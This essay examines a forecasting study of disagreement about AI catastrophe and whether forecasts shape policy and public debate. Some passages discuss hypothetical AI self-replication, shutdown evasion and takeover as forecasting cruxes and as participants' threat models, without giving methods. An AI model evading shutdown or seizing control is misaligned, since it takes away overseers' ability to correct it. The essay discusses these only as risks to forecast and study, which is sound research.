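In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes one that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had each given AI extinction by 2100 less than a 1% chance in XPT. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned group.

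Participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. They argued on a private forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. In each call, they had to summarise the other person's position before looking for evidence that might distinguish their views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

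The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Only one of the six credited the discussions, which had made it seem more likely that AI could take over without killing everyone. Three of the six said they lowered their forecasts because politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and one participant halved a forecast of 60%, partly because leading figures in the field had signed a public statement about the danger. There was no comparison group that followed the news but did not debate, so nobody can say how much the debate contributed.

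Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them. Their average fell slightly, though their median rose. One doubled a very low forecast because most other people's were higher. Another estimated a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. Because a forecast that is expected to rise should already be higher, this participant multiplied it by ten. That brought it to only one in ten million, and the participant later raised it again.

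Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants could explain the sceptics' arguments that extinction would take many steps, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for AI risk rests mostly on theory. The sceptics could explain the concerned group's arguments that AI is improving quickly, that nobody knows how to make it reliably pursue human goals, and that competition might make companies careless.

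A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's view left out that group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right. With five independent steps that each have a 50% chance of going well, the risk is about 3% if catastrophe requires all five to go wrong, and about 97% if survival requires all five to go right. One concerned participant had described the two camps' reasoning in almost exactly these terms, calling one "default-success" and the other "default-failure". Debating how likely any single step is will not settle which calculation to use.

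### What a crux is worth

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, events that might happen by 2030 and change someone's estimate of the risk by 2100. They made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. For each event, participants estimated its probability and the risk if it happened. The researchers could then calculate the risk estimate if it did not happen, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the participant's current forecast.

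The following example uses invented numbers. The event is that, by 2030, independent testers find that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe today | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that testers find the ability | 40% | 10% |
| Risk if they find it | 35% | 5.5% |
| Risk if they don't | 10% | 0.5% |

The worried forecaster's numbers are consistent, because 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%. To measure how much this forecaster would learn, the researchers use a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a change of forecast from p to r has the size

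r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

This is 0.061 if the testers find the ability and 0.037 if they don't. The average, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.046. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.500 on average, so the crux is worth about 9% of a perfect answer. For the sceptic, it is worth about 11%, because on the logarithmic scale a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%. In the real study, the median participant's own best crux was worth about 5% of a perfect answer in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

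A crux can be informative to both people without bringing them closer together, so the researchers also measured how much each crux would be expected to narrow the gap. They again used a logarithmic scale, but percentage points show the idea. The two invented forecasters are now 19 points apart. If the testers find the ability, the gap grows to 29.5 points, and if they don't, it shrinks to 9.5. The forecasters put the chance of the testers finding it at 40% and 10%, which the researchers' method combines into about 21%. The expected gap is therefore about 14 points.

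The gap shrinks in this example only because the forecasters disagree about what the testers will find. If both had given the finding a 40% chance, the expected gap would have stayed at 19 points, because the average forecast each person expects to hold later must equal their current one. For a question to be a good crux, people must therefore disagree about whether something will happen but broadly agree about what it would mean.

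### The best crux and its limits

One of the best cruxes in the real study, close to the invented one, was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. In the study's worked example of a typical case, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9% could expect this crux to close the gap between them by about one percentage point, or 5% of it.

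Most of that narrowing would come if METR did not find the feared abilities. The median concerned participant would then lower their estimate from 25% to about 23%, reassured by years of progress without them. If METR did find them, the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, which would still leave the two sides far apart. But the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance that METR would find them.

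People could argue even about the wording of this crux. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong asked what evading shutdown meant. It might mean that an AI system rents computers from several companies and starts a new copy whenever someone deletes an old one, or that it breaks into a secure computing centre, which is much harder.

Other cruxes would be expected to push people apart. One was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimate of the risk. In that case the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%, while most sceptics would not change their forecasts. The most informative crux for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would put the risk of AI extinction at 5% or more. The researchers think that participants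 were treating their peers' opinions as a sign of good new evidence, rather than planning simply to copy them. Even so, a change of mind in one camp would do little to persuade the other.

People on the same side also disagreed about what some events would mean. Ten participants said a year of world economic growth above 15% by 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI. The median participant on each side would learn nothing about the risk from whether American growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or from whether the government required companies to test AI before release.

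These measurements depend on people knowing what would change their minds, and they may not. The concerned group expected to change their forecasts little if governments adopted particular AI policies, yet growing political interest in AI was the most common reason they gave for lowering their forecasts that spring. Their answers also depended on how long they thought. In ten-minute forecasts, they said two deadly AI incidents of increasing size would raise their median estimate to 37%. When they spent about an hour on much the same question, they said such incidents would lower it to 17%. A crux measured at 5% could easily turn out to matter much more or less when the event happens.

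### Agreement about the next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included human extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and typical well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The table shows each group's median probability that at least one of these outcomes would happen in each period. The medians come from separate questions, so they may not add up to 100%.

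| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in the thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole millennium, the concerned group gave AI a 40% chance of doing severe harm, and the sceptics gave it 30%. The sceptics did not dismiss the danger, and several called even their own low figures for this century worryingly high. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics.

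The groups disagreed mainly about what would happen after that. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected some important tasks to still need people, robots to lag behind software, and companies or governments to hold back some powerful systems. They also doubted that AI systems would develop goals that gave them a reason to kill everyone. Concerned participants thought many goals would give AI such a reason, since people compete with it for resources and might try to switch it off.

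The agreement has limited significance because it depends on counting misery along with extinction, and because nobody will check a forecast for 3023. The difference in timing also matters for policy. Governments have to act before they fully understand the danger if most of it falls in this century, but they have time to learn first if it is spread over a thousand years.

Rosenberg and colleagues think some of the disagreement comes from broader beliefs about the world, not just about AI. The sceptics usually started from the fact that the world changes slowly and that clever theories about its future tend to fail. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had wiped out many large mammals. Both sides thought extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill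 everyone or that people would survive alongside something much cleverer than themselves.

### Do events do better than arguments?

Tetlock and Mellers had hoped that forecasting would make people less extreme. In 2019, they and Hal Arkes published some evidence in the journal *Cognition* that taking part in forecasting tournaments moderated people's political attitudes. That result may not carry over to views on AI catastrophe. Political forecasters usually learn within months whether they were wrong, which extinction forecasters can't do. Moderation is also a strange goal when one person puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 25%, because the truth may not be in between.

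LEAP can test whether people revise their views in response to events rather than opponents. In the summer of 2025, its panellists used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician and writer Nate Silver, to forecast how important AI would be by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same question again in April and May 2026.

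| Average expected level | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups halved in nine months, although nobody had asked them to persuade each other. AI was improving quickly throughout. METR measures the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, where a task's length is the time it takes human experts. When the 2026 survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes.

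A rise in the average doesn't show that the panel was learning correctly. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. One level can be the difference between a technology as important as electricity and one as important as agriculture. Some of these people probably reacted to the same news in opposite ways, and others may just have answered differently on a different day. If the average keeps rising in later surveys, that would suggest panellists react too slowly, because they could have predicted their own revisions. The scale also measures how important AI will be, not how dangerous, so LEAP's experts and superforecasters could agree on it completely and still disagree about catastrophe.

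### Failure or finding?

The pessimistic reading is that scored argument doesn't work. FRI chose articulate, cooperative people, paid them, moderated their calls and gave them eight weeks, yet hardly anyone said the other side had changed their mind. Supporters of forecasting had hoped that rival camps would agree in advance how much confidence to give up if events went against them. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the best available events would close only about 5% of the gap between the camps.

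Some readers of FRI's summary looked for the problem in the concerned group's arguments rather than in the method. One commenter suggested that the group relied on theory because anyone predicting something unprecedented has to argue against the historical record. Another thought this was probably true, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are still usually wrong. If an argument can't persuade clever people chosen for their good forecasting records, this commenter wrote, it probably isn't good enough. The commenter also thought that AI safety researchers had more reason to be biased, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while superforecasters would lose little by admitting that the risk was 2% or 3%.

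This criticism gives too much weight to the sceptics' resistance. Researchers chose them because they still put the risk below 1% in XPT, so the study left out the people most likely to be persuaded. Their good forecasting records also came mostly from subjects other than AI. The sceptics' arguments also persuaded hardly any of the specialists. With 11 people on each side, the study can show that these people were hard to persuade, but not which side should have changed its mind.

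People rarely change sides even in academic research. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked on studies with their opponents. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Many came away with a better idea of when each theory held. Unlike FRI's participants, who mostly had arguments to discuss, these scholars had new results.

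The more hopeful reading is that the study clarified where the two sides disagree. It gave good evidence against two popular explanations: that the sceptics hadn't understood the case for AI risk, and that the sides expected very different things by 2030. It also showed that both sides might care more about evidence that AI systems can do specific dangerous things. A funder could pay for better tests of this without first deciding who was right.

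But people can find points of disagreement without forecasting. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the arguments that guests made about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast into disagreements about definitions, facts, causes and morals. FRI's forecasts added a measure of how much each point mattered. Without them, FRI might have concluded that the two sides should study economic growth, which people often discuss, even though the typical participant would have learned nothing about the risk from the result.

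Most of the study's cruxes resolve by 2030. Participants have already recorded how much the results should change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, so researchers can ask them again and see whether their estimates change that much. Anyone who ignores a result they had called important will at least have to explain why.

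## Do forecasts reach decisions and public argument?

Officials, company boards and journalists have not promised to say what would change their minds. They can ignore a forecast without explaining why, and when they use one, outsiders may not be able to tell what difference it made. The best evidence of influence is a public record of somebody deciding differently because of a forecast. A citation is weaker, because people often quote numbers that support what they already wanted to say. A forecaster's account of influencing a decision in private is weaker still, because nobody else can check it.

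### What forecasters can point to

XPT's part in Coefficient Giving's call for better AI benchmarks is still the best public example of forecasts informing a decision. Most participants underestimated how fast AI would improve, but faster progress only strengthened the case for funding harder tests. Coefficient Giving might have made the same decision from rising benchmark scores alone. Rosenberg says FRI has also done research that Coefficient Giving commissioned to guide its grants, though he doesn't say which grants would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

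Citations are more common. Rosenberg lists citations of FRI's work in the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research for governments, and in reports by RAND, an American policy research organisation. The *New York Times*, *The Economist* and Bloomberg have also cited its work on subjects such as the economy, biological attacks and extinction. These citations bring the figures to people who never visit a forecasting platform, but Rosenberg gives no example of one that changed a recommendation or a budget.

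FRI is in contact with the Congressional Budget Office, which publishes projections of US economic growth and employment. If forecasts about AI led the office to change those projections, outsiders could see the change and later judge whether it was an improvement.

Outsiders can't assess FRI's confidential advice to AI companies, so FRI asked its funders to assess those cases. The funders' reaction is hard to interpret, because Coefficient Giving has closed its Forecasting Fund but still makes some forecasting grants. Rosenberg also says that senior American security officials became interested in ForecastBench when its results suggested that AI could soon match the best human forecasters. Their interest may have led to something, but he can't share the details.

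In the comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a researcher involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, proposed a way to estimate how much influence forecasts have. It multiplies an organisation's budget by the share spent by teams that use forecasts, and then by the share of that spending that forecasts redirected. As an invented example, if an organisation spends $1 billion a year, such teams spend 2% of it and forecasts redirect 5% of that, then forecasts have moved $1 million. This would not show whether the money did more good in its new place. The researcher expects most organisations that are interested in forecasts to do nothing substantive with them, and knew of no randomised trial on the question but was working on one.

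### Platforms that governments tried

American intelligence agencies have run the longest official trial of scored forecasting. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, describe the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which opened on the agencies' classified network in 2010. About 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on it, trading points instead of money. One official estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market 10 to 20 times in total.

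The agencies did no better with the Good Judgment Project. They circulated its training material to analysts, but none of the 25 people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put such polled forecasts into a finished report.

The market struggled mainly because no office wanted to run it. The National Intelligence Council took it on and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job. Funding ran out in 2020.

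Other programmes ended too. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists 14 American government forecasting programmes since 1994. Eleven had shut by 2022, though several were research projects that had finished. One of the 11, a market on world events, closed in 2003, the year it began, after a controversy about people betting on national security. Of the other three programmes, the intelligence agencies' market had already lost its funding by 2022, and the newest, INFER, has since closed. The remaining one is a CIA task force on political instability, which relies mainly on statistical models.

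Ciocca and colleagues thought the United States might learn from Cosmic Bazaar, a British government platform that opened in April 2020. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made forecasts there within a year, though only about 200 took part regularly each month. In 2023, INFER said Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters and announced that the two platforms would ask identical questions on subjects including AI.

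These figures show that civil servants were willing to make forecasts, but Ciocca and colleagues did not measure whether anyone used them. Newport has since written that Britain closed its "internal forecasting market". Cosmic Bazaar is the most likely candidate, although it was a polling site and not strictly a market. Newport gives no date or reason, so we have only his word that it closed.

INFER's closure is better documented. The platform began as Foretell at Georgetown University, moved to the University of Maryland as INFER with seed money from Open Philanthropy, and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2024. In 2022, its organisers expected to open two more platforms that year for civilian agencies, the military and the intelligence services. Two years later, RAND mentioned classified government sites only as something INFER had hoped to add.

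At the end of 2024, RAND published a review of the programme's impact. The programme's forecasters had made 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year. RAND's researchers were comparing some of these with their own analysts' forecasts of China's ability to make lithography machines, which print circuits on computer chips. One researcher expected the results to "help inform proposed policy actions". Other researchers had collected forecasts about Russian disinformation before Germany's election, or planned to use forecasts about African security in future commentaries. Most of the benefits were still expected, and RAND named no decision that the forecasts had changed.

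In May 2025, RAND still wanted the programme to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions. It has since closed the platform, without giving a date or a reason, and left a read-only archive. The archive records 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions. RAND has kept the forecasters' rankings and the record of how the crowd's forecasts changed, but apparently not the 183,752 explanations that people wrote for their forecasts.

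Money may have been part of the reason, since the original funder was winding down its forecasting programme, but nobody has said that RAND still depended on that funding. The founder of Cultivate Labs, the company that ran the platform, says that in twenty years of working with more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks, clients have cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers did not use the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. The founder was not writing about RAND in particular, and someone who sells forecasting software has a reason to blame the customers. Still, the explanation matches what happened to the intelligence agencies' market.

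In 2022, Ciocca and colleagues' interviewees gave an average probability of 74% that the American government would adopt a crowd-forecasting platform within five to ten years. That period runs until 2032, so the government may still adopt one. But nobody defined "adopt", so a pilot project that analysts ignored might count.

### Why officials leave them alone

Samotin and colleagues sorted their interviewees' answers into five explanations. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews, decision-makers' lack of interest in 56%, and doubt or ignorance about the forecasts' accuracy in 48%. Difficult software and hard-to-follow methods each came up in only 8%. These are opinions, mostly from people with some connection to forecasting, and the researchers inferred the explanations from advice about how to make new programmes last. Even so, the top three came up far more often than the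 other two.

Scoring seems to put some officials off because it shows who was wrong, which is also why its supporters recommend it. One interviewee thought that mid-level staff would worry about a system that recorded their mistakes. Another said that the market gave a junior analyst's forecast the same weight as a senior one's, which threatens people who have built careers on their expertise. Middle managers may therefore avoid scoring for the same reason as Tetlock's famous experts, to protect their reputations.

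A more respectable explanation for the lack of interest is that, as one interviewee argued, most important foreign-policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would prevent a loss of £200 million. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 5%. A minister who believes 20% and one who believes 40% should both buy it, so more research into which is right wouldn't change the decision. But a forecast that lowered the estimate from 8% to 3% would reverse it.

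This also qualifies a common argument for forecasting. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal for a new American programme, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, notes that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars and concludes that making forecasts one percentage point more accurate would be worth tens of billions. That is true only if the better forecasts change leaders' decisions. Sempere (2026), in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, sees the same gap in prediction markets, because betting that a law will fail does nothing about the law, whereas buying a company's shares can help the company succeed.

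Newport argues that forecasters answer the wrong questions. He found that senior officials often didn't know which risks to look at, while forecasters spent weeks perfecting the wording of questions that nobody in government had asked. People who built AI forecasting tools told him that their users wanted help finding the important questions more than they wanted probabilities.

Senior officials and the minister's private office must clear advice before it reaches a minister, and Newport expects them to send back a bare percentage as too technical. He says some ministers he worked with couldn't read a graph properly. When he asked dozens of policy officials about the big forecasting reports, most laughed and said they had no time, and others asked what the platforms were. Newport runs workshops for officials and thinks donors should have paid for more of them, so he has a stake in this diagnosis.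 But he also says effective altruist organisations, whose staff admire forecasting and know the jargon, seldom change their decisions because of forecasts. If he is right, more training alone won't solve the problem.

Other evidence seems to contradict him about percentages. Most of the current and former officials whom Ciocca and colleagues interviewed said they would rather have a percentage than a phrase such as "moderately likely", which most of them took to mean between 50% and 75%. American intelligence agencies have an official scale on which "likely" means 55% to 80%. Yet a writer for The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments, reports that only a tiny fraction of them used the scale, and that an email or phone call often served the reader better. People may sincerely tell an interviewer that they want numbers and still not use them at work.

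Experiments suggest that telling people probabilities often does little to change their decisions. Samotin and colleagues cite a prominent study in which telling homeowners their risk of flooding had almost no effect on their willingness to buy flood insurance. Medical patients, too, often respond little to the probabilities of a treatment's benefits and harms. Ministers might make better use of probabilities because they decide for others, not themselves, and have advisers to help them, but an AI catastrophe is much harder to imagine than the dangers homeowners and patients face.

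Officials may also have had good reason to doubt the forecasts. Samotin and colleagues accept research that found the intelligence agencies' prediction market more accurate than ordinary reports. The reports rarely gave numbers, so the researchers relied on readers to judge what probability each one implied. Mandel (2019) reanalysed the results and found that the readers' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's, and slightly more accurate once they had read the reports. Analysts who ignored the market may therefore have lost little accuracy.

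### Putting the forecast inside the advice

Most of the proposed remedies make forecasts less prominent. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (May 2026), Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro recommended adding forecasts to methods that intelligence analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red-team exercises, in which analysts argue an opponent's case. The founder of Cultivate Labs has similarly concluded that a bare "63%" means little to senior managers but can be useful within a wider account of what might happen.

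This should make forecasts easier to accept, and it answers Newport's complaint about clearance but not his complaint about the questions. To address that, the Federation of American Scientists recommends that the officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions, and that a formal review examine how the forecasts affected decisions. Such a review would produce the evidence that is now missing. But a forecast that is one paragraph in a ten-page memo is harder to credit or blame for the final decision, so fitting forecasts more closely into normal work will make their effect harder to measure.

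Many of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees thought a powerful sponsor would help more than better software. A senior official who asked to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing would give analysts a reason to look at it. Three in five interviewees also favoured requiring analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents of the rule feared that analysts would treat it as a formality.

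Sponsors leave office, however, and their successors may have other priorities. The American intelligence agencies used to publish a long-range forecast called *Global Trends*, which nobody scored. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports that the director of national intelligence ended it, accusing its writers of pursuing a political agenda. Former officials said that its warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. A scored record might have helped the writers answer the charge of bias, but only on questions that had already resolved, and many of the report's long-range claims would not have.

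### How forecasts are used in argument

A forecast can matter in public debate without changing any particular decision. XPT's extinction estimates are the best example, because people have used them for incompatible purposes.

| Who used the estimates | What they cited | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| A contributor to an effective altruist forum | The superforecasters' low estimates | Worried people should become less worried |
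| Narayanan and Kapoor | The wide disagreement among forecasters | Governments should not base policy on such estimates |
| A critic of FRI | The superforecasters' 1% for extinction from any cause, mistaken for their AI figure | The estimate is absurd, and FRI may have made companies' policies worse |
| Karger | Both groups' medians | Readers can say how far they differ from each group, and why |

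None of these conclusions follows necessarily from XPT's results. Readers may take the gap between superforecasters and experts as a reason to relax, to ignore both groups or to look more closely, depending on whom they already trusted. The estimates did at least make the four arguments easier to compare, because the definitions were public and anyone could check that the critic had quoted the wrong number.

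Sceptics also cite forecasting researchers against forecasts. According to *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, Ben Landau-Taylor of the consultancy Bismarck Analysis cited Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's proposal for better tournaments, which discusses what would make long-run forecasts useful. He concluded that forecasts of AGI's arrival were very far from meeting its conditions. The researchers had described the weaknesses of long-run forecasts in order to overcome them.

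A forecaster's ranking may reach more people than the forecasts do. In *Open Thread 419*, Scott Alexander told his readers that the winner of his forecasting contest deserved their trust on geopolitics and had appeared on the American television programme *The Daily Show*. The contest had 2,975 entrants, so doing well in it is evidence of skill at that kind of question.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* had seen people make a similar inference about AI, citing second and third place in the AI Digest's survey as a reason to listen to those who finished there. Quoting only the rank leaves out that respondents with earlier AGI dates did about as well as those with later ones.

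On this account, the survey was meant to establish what informed people expected and to identify the best forecasters, not to produce predictions for important decisions. By that standard it has had some success, since others have referred to Epoch AI's analysis of the results. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program* was harsher about Metaculus and INFER. The commenter found their observable impact underwhelming for the money Open Philanthropy had put in, and doubted that private influence made up the difference.

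Unscored predictions have probably reached more people than scored ones. Popular YouTube videos have retold the story in *AI 2027*. A story is easier to remember than a median, and people can follow it without understanding resolution criteria. It is also easier to misread. Readers may think its authors considered 2027 the most likely date for AGI, but one of them, Eli Lifland, gave a later date.

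The scored and unscored forecasts are partly connected, though. *AI 2027* influenced which questions the AI Digest asked, and so what Epoch AI later checked. Forecasting venues have also helped some people become known. One reply to Marcus listed successful forecasters who later did influential work on AI, including Lifland and a former top Manifold trader who went on to METR. They might have done the same work without entering a tournament.

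Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have also affected what people do with their money and careers. The careers charity 80,000 Hours considers them in its advice. Another commenter on the Open Philanthropy announcement guessed that research on AI timelines had shifted more altruistic funding in recent years than any other research. The guess is plausible for donors who already cared about AI, but the commenter gave no figures. Even if it is right, it doesn't show how much of the money moved because of scoring, since timelines research includes individual researchers' own models as well as the medians of scored crowds.
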